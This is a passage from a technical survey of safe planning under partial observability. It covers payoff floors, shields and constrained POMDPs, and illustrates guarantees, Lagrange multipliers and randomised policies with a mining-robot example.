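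The agent has to compare this number with the best payoff it can still guarantee. As the first section explained, that payoff depends only on the belief support $B$, so we write it as $G(B)$. The robot can guarantee 25 by sensing while both types of ore are possible, and 50 once it knows the type.

The floor allows action $a$ after a history if, for every state $s$ in the support and every observation that might follow,

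$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,G(B') \ge \rho,$$

where $B'$ is the support after that action and observation. For the robot with a floor of 12, the test gives these results:

| Action | Payoff it can guarantee | Allowed at the start (requirement 12) | Allowed after one failure (requirement 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 mining | 0 | No | No |
| Type-2 mining | 0 | No | No |
| Safe mode | 12.5 | Yes | No |
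| Sensor | 25 | Yes | Yes |

The robot can therefore try safe mode once, but if that fails it has to sense. Its worst run then pays 12.5.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a policy meets the floor if and only if it always chooses allowed actions. A disallowed action has some possible result after which no continuation can guarantee the floor. An allowed action leaves a new requirement no greater than what the agent can guarantee from the new support, so another allowed action is always available. The requirement $\rho$ never exceeds the largest payoff any run could have. The gap between the floor and the payoff collected so far is $\gamma^n\rho$, so any shortfall shrinks to zero in the long run as $\gamma^n$ does.

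The same formula shows that the agent has to remember only its belief and the current requirement $\rho$, though the belief alone is not enough, as the previous section showed. After any history, the agent must maximise the average of $F$ while keeping $F$ at or above $\rho$ in every run. The belief determines the averages and the possible runs, so two histories with the same belief and the same $\rho$ pose the same problem, and the same continuation is best for both.

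### A game against the worst luck

To apply the test, the planner must know $G(B)$ for every support that can arise. Chatterjee and colleagues obtain these values from a system of equations, one for each support:

$$x_B = \max_{a}\ \min_{o}\ \big[R(B,a) + \gamma\,x_{B'}\big].$$

The minimum is over the observations possible after action $a$, and $B'$ is again the resulting support. The system's only solution is $x_B = G(B)$.

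Equations of this form also describe a game between two players. The agent picks an action to maximize the payoff, and then an adversary, who replaces chance, picks the possible observation that minimizes it, regardless of its probability. The adversary therefore makes safe mode fail whenever failure would hurt the robot, although the model gives failure a probability of 40%.

For the robot, the equations take only a few lines to solve. Mined ore is worth 100 and a failed robot 0. If the robot knows the type, mining in the matching mode gives $\tfrac12 \times 100 = 50$. Let $x$ be the value when both types are possible. Then

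$$x = \max\{\,0,\ 0,\ \min(50,\tfrac12 x),\ \tfrac12\times 50\,\},$$

with the four terms standing for type-1 mining, type-2 mining, safe mode and the sensor. The last term makes $x$ at least 25. Safe mode gives at most half of $x$, so it cannot be the largest term, and $x$ must be 25.

A computer can find the same values by setting every $x_B$ to zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. In the robot's case, the first pass gives mined ore its value of 100, the second gives a known type its 50, and the third gives the starting support its 25. After that nothing changes. If rewards are never negative, each pass gives values at or below the correct ones, so a planner that runs out of time can use the values it has. It may forbid some acceptable actions, but it will never allow one that breaks the floor. If some rewards are negative, the planner can first add a constant to all of them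 to make them nonnegative and raise the floor to match.

The computation can take time exponential in the size of the problem, and no algorithm can avoid this in every case. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether an agent can meet a given floor is EXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Many problems are far easier because only a few supports ever arise.

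The equations also require observable rewards, meaning that an action must earn the same reward in states that look alike. Suppose an agent has already earned 10 if it is in state X and 0 if it is in state Y, and it cannot tell which state it is in. Its only action now earns 0 in X and 10 in Y. Without discounting, every run totals 10. But a planner that adds the worst past reward to the worst future reward calculates a total of 0, so it rejects a policy that meets a floor of 10. Without observable rewards, computing the exact values is at least as hard as a problem in automata theory that was still open in 2017, but the planner can still use underestimates.

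### Searching among the allowed actions

To find an allowed policy with a good average payoff, Chatterjee and colleagues adapt POMCP, a planner that David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. Before each step, POMCP simulates many possible futures, each starting from a state drawn from the current belief, and stores the results in a tree that branches on actions and observations. Within the tree, it mostly tries actions that have done well so far, but it keeps trying the others in case the early results were misleading. Beyond the edge of the tree, it follows a fixed rule, such as choosing actions at random. When the simulations end, the agent takes the action with the best average payoff, observes the result and starts again.

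The adapted version, G-POMCP, stores the belief support and the remaining requirement at each node of the tree. It considers only actions that the floor allows, both in simulation and in real execution.

POMCP represents its belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. An unlikely state can drop out of the sample, so it would be dangerous to use the particles to determine which actions are allowed. G-POMCP instead uses the support, which it updates separately from the list of possible transitions. As long as the floor is attainable at the start, every run meets it, even if the particles represent the belief badly enough to lower the average.

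G-POMCP's average payoffs in its 2017 tests, given in the previous section, are least certain for the hallway, which had as few as 20 runs per floor. Computing the guaranteed values was quick despite the exponential bound. It took 184 seconds for RockSample, which has 10,207 states, and 2 seconds for the hallway, which has 2,039. Each decision then took about 0.8 seconds in RockSample and about 1.3 seconds in the hallway.

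G-POMCP approximates the best average but never relaxes the floor. Finding the exact best average was still an open problem in 2017, even for agents that see the state. The problem is easy when the floor is the highest the agent can guarantee, because the planner keeps only the actions that attain the maximum in the equations and optimises among those. With a lower floor, the agent has some slack, but using it early restricts its later choices.

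### Beyond-worst-case synthesis

The idea of maximising an average among strictly safe policies came from research on games. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, named the problem beyond-worst-case synthesis. In their example, a commuter has to reach work within 60 minutes. Driving is fastest on average, at 33 minutes, but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. A plan that is faster on average than cycling and still meets the limit is to go to the station and return home for the bicycle only if the train is delayed three times in a row. This takes at most 58 minutes, and about 37.5 on average.

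*Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014), a shorter account, explains how to find such plans. The planner redraws the map so that each point records both a place and the time already spent. It deletes every point from which the commuter could not be sure of arriving in time, then minimises the average travel time over the remaining points. The time spent has the same role here as the remaining requirement. If all times are whole minutes, there are finitely many points before the deadline, so the planner can find the exact optimum. A discounted requirement can take infinitely many values, which is probably part of why the exact problem is harder with discounting.

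The commuter always knows where they are, so the example does not involve partial observation. Bruyère and colleagues left games with imperfect information for later work, and Chatterjee and colleagues studied such games with discounted payoffs.

In some problems where only the long-run average reward matters, a strict guarantee barely reduces the expected average. Bruyère and colleagues combine the policy with the best expected value and the policy with the best worst case. The agent follows the first for a fixed number of steps and adds up its rewards. If the total is too low, it follows the second for long enough to make up the shortfall before returning to the first. Longer phases make shortfalls exponentially rarer, so the expected average can come arbitrarily close to the best possible without a guarantee. This works in parts of a problem where the agent can stay forever and guarantee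 the required average. The mining robot cannot make up a shortfall this way, because discounting reduces the value of later rewards.

However, a long-run average can hide very long bad spells. In *Optimising Expectation with Guarantees for Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Gaba and Guha (2025) give the example of a power plant that has to supply 10 megawatts on average. It could meet this target by producing 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing for the rest, which would be useless to a hospital if nobody can store the energy. They therefore require that, from some time onwards, every step begins a stretch of limited length with a sufficient average.

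They then maximise the expected value under this stricter requirement for agents that see the state. If the maximum length is fixed, the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and in that length. The best policy under a sure guarantee needs only finite memory and no randomisation, and it switches only once from pursuing the average to securing the guarantee. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces the expected value with a second threshold, which the agent must reach with probability one or arbitrarily close to one.

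### Guarantees about forbidden states

Many safety requirements concern states rather than payoffs. For example, a rover must not run out of fuel or drive into a rock. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* considers requirements that the agent reach a goal with probability one and have no chance of entering a forbidden state.

A belief support is winning if some policy meets both parts from every belief with that support. A winning region is a set of winning supports. A list of safe states would not be enough. For example, a mining robot with no sensor and no safe mode can mine safely if it knows that the ore is type 1, or if it knows that the ore is type 2, but it has no safe way to mine if both are possible. However, a policy that works for a whole set of possible states also works for any part of that set.

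A shield is a filter that blocks any action that might take the agent out of the winning region. It resembles the test for allowed actions, but it needs only the support, since no amount of reward can make up for entering a forbidden state. A shield for the original mining robot would block both kinds of type-specific mining at the start and permit safe mode without limit. The robot would never fail permanently, but as the previous section showed, it could still lose most of its payoff through delay.

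A shield also cannot force the agent to make progress, so the agent could drive back and forth between two safe squares forever. The paper proves that the agent reaches the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every allowed action in the situations that keep recurring. A policy that always gives each allowed action a fixed, nonzero chance meets this condition, though the agent may take a long time to reach the goal.

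Computing the winning region is hard because there can be so many supports. Junges and co-authors avoid listing them by using a solver for logical formulas to look for policies that react only to the latest observation. When the solver finds a policy that wins from some supports, the method treats reaching those supports as equivalent to reaching the goal and searches again. The region grows with each round, and a shield built from it is safe even if the search stops early.

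The method finished all twelve grid problems in a test with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. A standard model checker working directly on the supports finished three. In one of the problems, a robot has to collect a valuable rock and leave dangerous ones alone. This problem has only 816 states but about $8 \times 10^{25}$ supports, and the method computed its region in 753 seconds.

### Shields for agents that learn or plan

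Shields are especially useful in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Without one, the agent has to enter a forbidden state to find out that doing so is bad. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, added shields to several learning algorithms that use neural networks. They trained one of these for 5,000 episodes on each of six tasks and counted the episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule:

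| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

These are averages over the tasks. The zeros follow from the theory, because the shields came from the same models that generated the tasks. The experiment also showed that shields helped the agents learn. In a maze with traps, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it experienced the reward much more often. Giving an agent the belief support without a shield helped less and did not make it safe.

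Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, applied shields to POMCP. They compared a shield that blocks unsafe actions only when the agent is about to act with one that also blocks them in the planner's simulations. The second usually gave better results, because under the first the planner's value estimates include rewards from unsafe futures that the shield will later prevent. In a refuelling task on a 9-by-9 grid, the first shield gave an average return of about −262 and the second about 905. Without a shield, the average return was 742, and the agent entered unsafe states 40 times per run.

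Unlike G-POMCP, which checks a separately updated support, these shields check only the particles, which Sheng and colleagues acknowledge may miss an unsafe state. They used 10,000 particles. If the planner draws them independently, a state with a probability of one in 10,000 is absent from the sample about 37% of the time. The shielded planners never entered an unsafe state in the experiments, but ten runs per method could easily have missed a rare failure.

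For large problems, the winning region takes too long to compute, so several researchers have divided the problem into parts. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split a grid into smaller areas in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*. Each area includes the squares the agent could enter on leaving it, so the local shield can also block unsafe exits. The agent may take an action only if every local shield permits it. Carr et al. prove that an agent restricted this way never enters a forbidden state.

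On a 10-by-10 maze, dividing the problem cut computation time from 598 seconds to 55. On a 20-by-20 maze, the undivided method ran out of time, while the divided one took about 27 minutes. The largest problem solved in parts has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest solved whole, which has 10,368. That gain, calculated from among the sizes they list, is smaller than the two orders of magnitude in problem size that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe. Agents with divided shields committed no violations. During learning, they completed 75% of runs successfully, compared with 90% under a single shield and 25% with none.

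### Whether the guarantees are too cautious

The most common complaint about hard guarantees is that they sacrifice too much to prevent very unlikely events. The experiments partly support this. In a task where an agent has to evade a faster robot, Carr and colleagues found that the shield blocked moves with only a tiny chance of a collision. An unshielded agent made those moves, rarely collided, and earned almost as much. In the largest rock-collecting problem that Sheng and colleagues tried, with 1.2 million states, the best shield lowered the average return from 1,008 to 540, although the unshielded planner had entered unsafe states only about twice per run.

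Some of this caution comes from the requirement itself. A designer may want to block any move with even a tiny chance of a fatal collision, despite the lost reward, but should not make a collision a forbidden state if it would only scratch the paint. In the rock-collecting task, sampling a bad rock lost 20 points and reaching the target earned 1,000, so an absolute ban on sampling bad rocks was out of proportion to the penalty.

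Other caution is a side effect of the method. For example, dividing a problem into parts can make a shield stricter than required. Sheng and colleagues describe a square from which a robot can reach its goal safely by first going back into the previous room. A shield for the whole building permits this, but the divided version rejects the square because the previous room, considered by itself, offers no guaranteed way out. Stopping a computation early or using a crude model can have a similar effect. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which applied shields to a driving simulator, had to use a conservative model of traffic and reports that shielding can limit an agent's performance excessively. More computation or a better model can reduce this kind of caution without weakening the guarantee.

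When violations are undesirable but tolerable, Carr and colleagues suggest training with a strict shield and then phasing it out. Their agents kept most of what they had learned, but the guarantee no longer held once the shield was gone, and a few violations followed. A later section covers another option, which is to let the agent break a floor or a ban with a small, stated probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) develops shields that allow this for agents that can observe the state.

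### When the model leaves something out

A shield guarantees safety only within the model used to build it. Like a worst-case value, it is unaffected by wrong probabilities as long as the model lists the right possible transitions, as Carr and colleagues prove. If the agent only has to avoid forbidden states, the list may also include transitions that never happen. These extra transitions make the shield stricter but not unsafe, though they can invalidate a guarantee of reaching the goal. For example, if the model contains a door that someone has since bricked up, the agent may stay safe but never get out.

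Whether a policy meets a payoff floor also depends on the rewards. The mining robot's policy for a floor of 5 yields 6.25 in its worst run, but if the ore is worth 70 instead of 100, that run yields only 4.375, which is below the floor.

Missing transitions are a more serious problem. Suppose the drill breaks once in a million times even when the robot mines in the correct mode, and the designer has left this out. In the model, the robot can guarantee up to 25, but in reality it cannot guarantee any positive floor, because the drill may break after sensing and safe mode may fail forever.

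In practice, the broken drill rarely makes the robot miss its floor. A robot with a floor of 5 uses the sensor only after two failures in safe mode, which happens in 16% of runs, so the drill makes it miss the floor in about one run in six million. More generally, a policy with a hard guarantee meets it in every run that the model includes, so the chance of a breach is at most the chance that an event omitted from the model occurs during the run. That chance can grow large in long runs. An event with a one-in-a-million chance at each step has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million steps.

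The designer could add every conceivable failure to the model, but then the agent might have no acceptable policy left. With the broken drill included, a planner with a floor of 5 would find no solution, even though the robot's average payoff would hardly change. A hard guarantee is therefore useful only if the designer can justify which events the agent must withstand and which to ignore. Bruyère and colleagues make this choice explicit. In their models, the adversary can make moves that are assigned zero probability, so the designer can protect against an event without estimating how likely it is.

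No number of trials can show that an outcome is impossible. An event with a probability of 0.3%, for example, has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent trials. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore offers a probabilistic guarantee. It uses observed transitions to compute a set of models, each with its own transition probabilities, that contains the true model with high confidence. The resulting shield keeps the probability of safety above a chosen level for every model in the set.

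*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) does something similar for errors in perception. It uses data to construct a set that contains the true error rates with a stated confidence. If the set does contain them, the agent stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $q^H$, where $q$ is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a single step. Even with $q = 0.99$, this guarantees only about a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps, though the true chance may be much higher.

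An agent may also observe something that is impossible under its model. No state is consistent with its history, so the belief support is empty and the shield has nothing to check. *Towards Responsible AI* notes that its shields have undefined behaviour when reality differs from the model. The designer has to choose a fallback in advance. A slow rover could stop and call for help, but a car on a motorway would need a different fallback.

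## Constrained POMDPs and limits on average cost

A designer who can live with some failures may prefer to limit their average cost instead of forbidding them. The standard model for this is the constrained POMDP. It adds a cost function $C(s,a) \ge 0$ and a limit $c$ to an ordinary POMDP, and asks for a policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le c.$$

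Both averages start from the initial belief and cover all randomness in the problem, including any random choices the policy makes. The limit applies only to the average from the start, so the expected remaining cost can rise above $c$ partway through a run. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

*Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) gives the example of maintaining bridges and airframes. Inspections are imperfect, and the owner wants the cheapest maintenance that keeps the chance of failure below something like one in a million. *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes a spoken dialogue system that loses 1 point of reward per turn and incurs a cost of 1 for a failed dialogue. Limiting that cost directly sets the success rate, which designers of such systems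 understand better than a value function. *MUJICA* (2026) uses the same definition for a robot with wheels on its legs, with constraints on contact forces and motors.

### A limit on the mining robot's failures

Suppose the mining robot incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 when it mines in the wrong mode. The robot can make this mistake only once in a run, so the expected cost is the probability of failure. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) suggests this method for any undesirable state, provided the process ends when the agent reaches it.

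Let the limit be 0.05. Sensing first never fails, but neither does safe mode forever, which pays more. That leaves these candidates:

| Policy | Expected value | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 mining at once | 45 | 0.1 |
| Safe mode once, then type-1 mining | 39 | 0.04 |
| Safe mode twice, then type-1 mining | 37.8 | 0.016 |
| Safe mode forever | 37.5 | 0 |

If the robot mines for type 1 at once, it exceeds the risk limit. The best deterministic policy is to try safe mode once and then guess, which has an average payoff of 39 and leaves a fifth of the permitted risk unused. The robot can do better by tossing a fair coin at the start. On heads it mines for type 1 at once, and on tails it stays in safe mode forever. Its average payoff is then $(45 + 37.5)/2 = 41.25$, and it fails with probability 0.05.

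The robot should take its risk at the start because a delay halves the value of the ore but does not reduce the cost of failure. Compared with staying in safe mode, guessing after $k$ failed attempts raises the average payoff by $7.5/5^k$ and the failure probability by $0.1 \times 0.4^k$. The gain per unit of failure probability is therefore $75/2^k$, so an immediate guess earns twice as much for the same risk as a guess after one failed attempt.

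### The multiplier as a price

Write $V_R(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward and $V_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost. The Lagrangian charges the policy a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_C(\pi) - c\big).$$

For a given policy $\pi$ that exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy respects the limit, $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $V_R(\pi)$. The constrained problem is therefore the same as maximising, over policies, the minimum of $L$ over $\lambda \ge 0$.

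Solution methods usually reverse the order and choose the price first:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[\max_\pi\big(V_R(\pi) - \lambda V_C(\pi)\big) + \lambda c\Big].$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the inner problem is an ordinary POMDP with the reward $R - \lambda C$, provided that reward and cost have the same discount factor, so any unconstrained planner can solve it. The optimal value of this POMDP plus $\lambda$ times the cost limit is an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy within the limit, because such a policy's expected cost is at most the limit.

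The lowest of these bounds is exact if policies may be random and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. We can see this by plotting each policy as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. Choosing randomly between two policies can achieve any point on the line segment between them, so the upper edge of the attainable region is concave. Some straight line therefore touches this edge from above at the cost limit, and its slope is the penalty per unit of cost that gives the lowest bound.

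For the mining robot, immediate type-1 mining is best when $\lambda$ is at most 75, so the inner maximum is $45 - 0.1\lambda$. Above 75, safe mode forever is best and the maximum is 37.5. Adding $0.05\lambda$ gives an upper bound that falls from 45 at $\lambda = 0$ to 41.25 at $\lambda = 75$, then rises. No policy within the limit can therefore average more than 41.25, and the coin toss achieves this average.

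The Lagrange multiplier is also the rate at which loosening the limit raises the average payoff. Raising the permitted failure probability from 0.05 to 0.06 would add 0.75 to the robot's average payoff. Once the limit reaches 0.1, the robot can always mine for type 1 immediately, so loosening the limit further doesn't raise the payoff and the multiplier is zero.

This 75 is also the penalty at which an unconstrained robot stops guessing. At that penalty, the two policies in the lottery are equally good, so the limit is needed to set the probability of each at one half.

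### Why the best policy may need a lottery

An agent that maximises only its average reward never gains from randomising, because a random mixture of policies cannot have a higher average reward than the best policy in it. Under a limit on average cost, randomising can help, because the policy with the highest reward may exceed the limit if used every time, while policies that stay below the limit may earn less reward than the limit allows.

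Researchers disagreed about this at first. Isom and colleagues looked only for deterministic policies, citing a theorem that these are sufficient in some constrained problems with a continuum of states. Kim and colleagues pointed out that the theorem does not apply to POMDPs, even though beliefs form a continuum, because it also requires the starting point and every transition to be spread smoothly over that continuum. An agent in a POMDP starts from a single known belief, and each action leads to only a few possible new ones.

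They back this up with a small example. An agent has one chance to press a button, which costs 1. Pressing it at once earns 1, and the expected reward falls by 10% with each step of waiting. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 0.95. Always pressing at once exceeds the limit. Waiting one step reduces the discounted cost to 0.9, but also reduces the discounted reward to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The best policy presses at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise never presses, which earns an expected reward of 0.95.

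Optimal policies need little randomness. In a fully observed problem with finitely many states and $K$ limits, some optimal policy randomises at most $K$ times, where each action beyond the first that it might choose in a state counts once. Deterministic policies are easier to explain and test, but they tend to earn less over an infinite horizon, as experiments by Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022) found.

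The robot must also remember that it has tossed its coin. After a failed attempt in safe mode, its belief is the same as at the start, so a robot that acted only on its belief would toss again. To stay within the 0.05 limit, it would have to lower its chance of guessing on each toss to 37.5%, and its average would drop to about 40.7.

### What the limit promises about one run

Half of the robot's runs carry a 10% risk of failure and the other half carry none, so the 5% risk is only an average. A company that sends out 1,000 such robots can expect about 50 failures, and that may be all it needs to know. But if someone owns a single robot and its coin has landed heads, the risk on that run is twice the stated limit.

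A limit on average cost also barely restricts how bad a single failure can be. If expected damage may be at most 5, a policy may cause damage of 100 in one run out of 20, or of 5 million in one run out of a million. The limit does bound the chance of a large loss. Since costs are never negative, an average limit of $c$ means that the probability of a run costing $x$ or more is at most $c/x$, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above $c$.

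A limit of zero bans all costs, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if no possible run incurs any. Under this limit, the robot stays in safe mode forever. Like a large penalty for failure, the ban prevents mining in the wrong mode but does not guarantee a positive payoff, because it covers only what the designer has counted as a cost.

Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that actual costs may exceed the limit. They consider limiting the cost of every run instead, but reject this because designers can rarely rule out a crash completely, so such a limit would often leave no acceptable policy, or only policies that perform poorly most of the time. This is a good reason to tolerate some failures, but it doesn't help a designer for whom a single large loss would be ruinous.

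### Dynamic programming with two values

Exact planners for ordinary POMDPs build plans backwards from the last step and discard those that are not best at any belief. Isom and colleagues adapted this method in 2008 by giving each plan two lists of values, one for the objective from each state and one for the cost. Their planner keeps a plan if, at some belief, it meets the cost limit and scores higher than every other plan that does. Checking this requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is harder than the check for ordinary POMDPs, so the method suits only small problems.

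One example is a monitor that has to report a change in a process as soon as possible, with at most a 20% chance of a false alarm. The change has a 1% chance of occurring at each step. After four rounds of computation, the method gave a rule that raises the alarm once the change is more than 40% likely, with an expected delay of about four steps. A common cautious rule would raise the alarm only once the change is 80% likely.

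Kim and colleagues object that this method applies the limit to every partial plan, although the problem limits only the cost of the whole plan. Suppose the limit is 50, the discount factor is 1/2 and some action costs 60 in every state. The method discards the action because 60 exceeds the limit, even though one step later it would count as only 30 and could be part of an acceptable plan.

Their own algorithm works with pairs consisting of a belief and an admissible cost, the expected cost that the agent may still incur. This allowance starts at $d_0 = c$ and changes after each action:

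$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The agent updates its remaining cost allowance much as it updates the remaining requirement under a payoff floor, except that it subtracts the cost it expected under its belief, not the cost it actually incurred. The algorithm samples a limited number of pairs of belief and remaining allowance. For each pair, it solves a small linear program to find the best lottery over the available plans that stays within the allowance. With one cost limit, the lottery needs at most two plans.

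When the agent draws a plan, it resets its allowance to that plan's expected cost. The mining robot's allowance rises from 0.05 to 0.1 if it draws immediate type-1 mining and falls to zero if it draws safe mode. These two values average 0.05, as the limit requires.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a flight-booking dialogue with 1,945 states, in which the system misheard the user 20% of the time. A stricter limit on wrong tickets led the system to ask more questions before booking, even though the reward included nothing for gathering information. The algorithm estimates costs from the sampled beliefs and can underestimate them, so its policy can exceed the limit.

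### Linear programming and column generation

Poupart and colleagues treat the problem as one linear program. Each variable is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a given action at a given belief. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these numbers, so the cost limit becomes a linear constraint. The remaining constraints ensure that the agent visits a belief only as often as its earlier actions lead there.

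For the mining robot, let $x$ be the number for type-1 mining and $y$ the number for safe mode, both at the starting belief. The robot holds this belief once at the start and again after each failed attempt in safe mode, which counts for $0.4 \times \tfrac12 = 0.2$. If the cost is now discounted like the reward, and we omit the less useful actions, the program is

$$\max\ 45x + 30y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x + y = 1 + 0.2y,\qquad 0.1x \le 0.05.$$

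The solution is $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.625$, which again gives 41.25. Whenever the robot holds this belief, it should mine for type 1 with probability $0.5/1.125 = 4/9$ and otherwise use safe mode. It no longer has to remember earlier tosses, because reward and cost now share a discount factor.

However, this policy fails in about 5.7% of runs. The program counts a failure at the second step as half a failure and later ones as less, so the robot can fail in more than 5% of runs while its discounted cost stays at 0.05. For the limit to apply to the probability of failure, the cost must be undiscounted.

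Most problems have too many reachable beliefs to list. Poupart and colleagues therefore choose a finite set and treat every other belief as a weighted mixture of those in the set. The reward computed this way is never below the true optimum, but the computed cost can be too high or too low. They calculate the exact cost of the resulting policy, and if it exceeds the limit, they solve the program again with a lower limit. Adding beliefs to the set narrows the gap between the computed reward and the reward the policy earns. In their experiments, this method ran faster and found better policies than Kim and colleagues' method.

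Column generation, another offline method, searches for the best lottery over complete policies. It starts with a few policies and alternates between two steps. First, a small linear program finds the best lottery over the current policies and the penalty per unit of cost that this lottery implies. Then an ordinary POMDP planner searches for a policy that does better under that penalty, and the method adds any such policy it finds to the set.

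For the mining robot, we could start with two policies, immediate type-1 mining and sensing first. The best lottery within the limit gives each a probability of one half and averages 35. Mining immediately instead of sensing first gains 20 but adds 0.1 to the risk, which implies a penalty of 200 per unit of risk. At that penalty, the best policy is safe mode forever, so we add it to the candidates. The next lottery mixes safe mode equally with immediate type-1 mining. It averages 41.25 and implies a penalty of 75. No policy does better at that penalty, so this lottery is optimal and the search stops.

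This approach can reuse any good unconstrained planner, but it has to solve a full POMDP in every round. An approximate planner may also miss a policy that would have improved the lottery.

### Tree search with an adjustable price

All these methods compute a policy in advance. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) extended constrained planning to much larger problems by searching only the futures that can follow from the current history. Its planner, CC-POMCP, adapts POMCP and needs only a simulator of the problem. It simulates futures with reward $R - \lambda C$, raising $\lambda$ when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the estimate is below the limit.

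In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) note that the planner needs many simulations to find the right penalty on cost and tends to be too cautious. Their alternative uses an accurate simulator to learn to predict costs before deployment, then cuts off branches whose predicted cost is too high. On several versions of the RockSample problem, it earned more reward than the fully observed version of CC-POMCP and exceeded the cost limit in fewer episodes. It can still fail if the training simulator is inaccurate. When the simulated sensor was much better than the real one, the agent trusted the sensor readings too much and exceeded the limit more often.

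Long plans are also difficult, because the search tree grows exponentially with their length. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) shortens the search by having the planner choose among ready-made controllers that each run for several steps. With 4 actions and 3 observations, a full tree of 12 steps has $12^{12}$, or about 9 trillion, branches. With 4 controllers that each last 4 steps and have 3 possible results, the tree has only $12^3 = 1{,}728$ branches.

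These controllers can also make the limit easier to keep. Jamgochian and colleagues prove that if each controller stays within the cost budget it receives when it starts, the expected cost of the whole policy stays within the limit, however early the search stops. Without such controllers, adjusting the weight on cost only guides the search towards acceptable policies, and the search may stop before it finds one.

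Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, replace the single price with an estimate of the whole trade-off between cost and reward at each node of the tree. Their planner finds the two options whose costs lie just below and just above the limit, $c_l$ and $c_h$, and picks the costlier one with probability

$$\frac{c - c_l}{c_h - c_l}.$$

For the mining robot, this is $(0.05 - 0)/(0.1 - 0) = 1/2$. A planner that adjusts a single penalty weight would have to settle on a weight near 75 to find the same mixture.

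Kurečka and colleagues compared their planner with CC-POMCP and with RAMCP, which ignores costs while it builds its search tree and then solves a linear program over that tree. The tasks were mazes with gold and traps, and a simulated vehicle that had to answer service requests in Manhattan on time. In Manhattan, CC-POMCP respected the limits but sometimes earned only a tenth as much reward as the new planner, because it refused almost every request. RAMCP often earned high rewards but broke the limit in at least half of the large problems with a nonzero limit. The new planner kept its measured average cost within the limit in about 74% of the Manhattan settings and exceeded it by at most 0.05 in the rest.

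The agent could see the state in these tests, so they do not show how the planners would compare when the state is hidden. They do suggest that whether a planner keeps a limit says little about its quality unless its reward is also known, since a planner that refuses every request also keeps costs low.

### Learning from a short memory

The planners above need a model or a simulator. An agent without either has to learn from experience, and under partial observability its best action may depend on its entire history. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) limit the agent's memory to a window of its last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations. They treat each possible window as a state of a fully observed constrained problem and prove a bound on how much this can distort rewards and costs.

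The proof relies on an assumption called filter stability. Suppose that two agents have different histories $h$ and $h'$, and then both take the same action $a$ and receive the same observation $o$. Their beliefs must move closer together by at least a fixed factor:

$$\big\|b^{h,a,o} - b^{h',a,o}\big\| \le (1-\kappa)\,\big\|b^{h} - b^{h'}\big\|, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two beliefs assign to the same event. Under this assumption, the history before the window can shift the agent's belief by at most $(1-\kappa)^l$.

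If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, this shift changes the expected reward of one step by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l$. It also changes the predicted observations, and so the future value, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Together these errors come to at most $2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)$ per step. Adding them up over the discounted future gives the bound on the error in a policy's total reward or cost:

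$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Filter stability is plausible when the state keeps changing at random, so that old information goes out of date. The mining robot example violates it because the type of ore never changes. If one robot has sensed type 1 and another has sensed type 2, a failed attempt in safe mode leaves their beliefs as far apart as before. With a short enough memory, either robot could forget what it had sensed, and later failures in safe mode would not restore the information.

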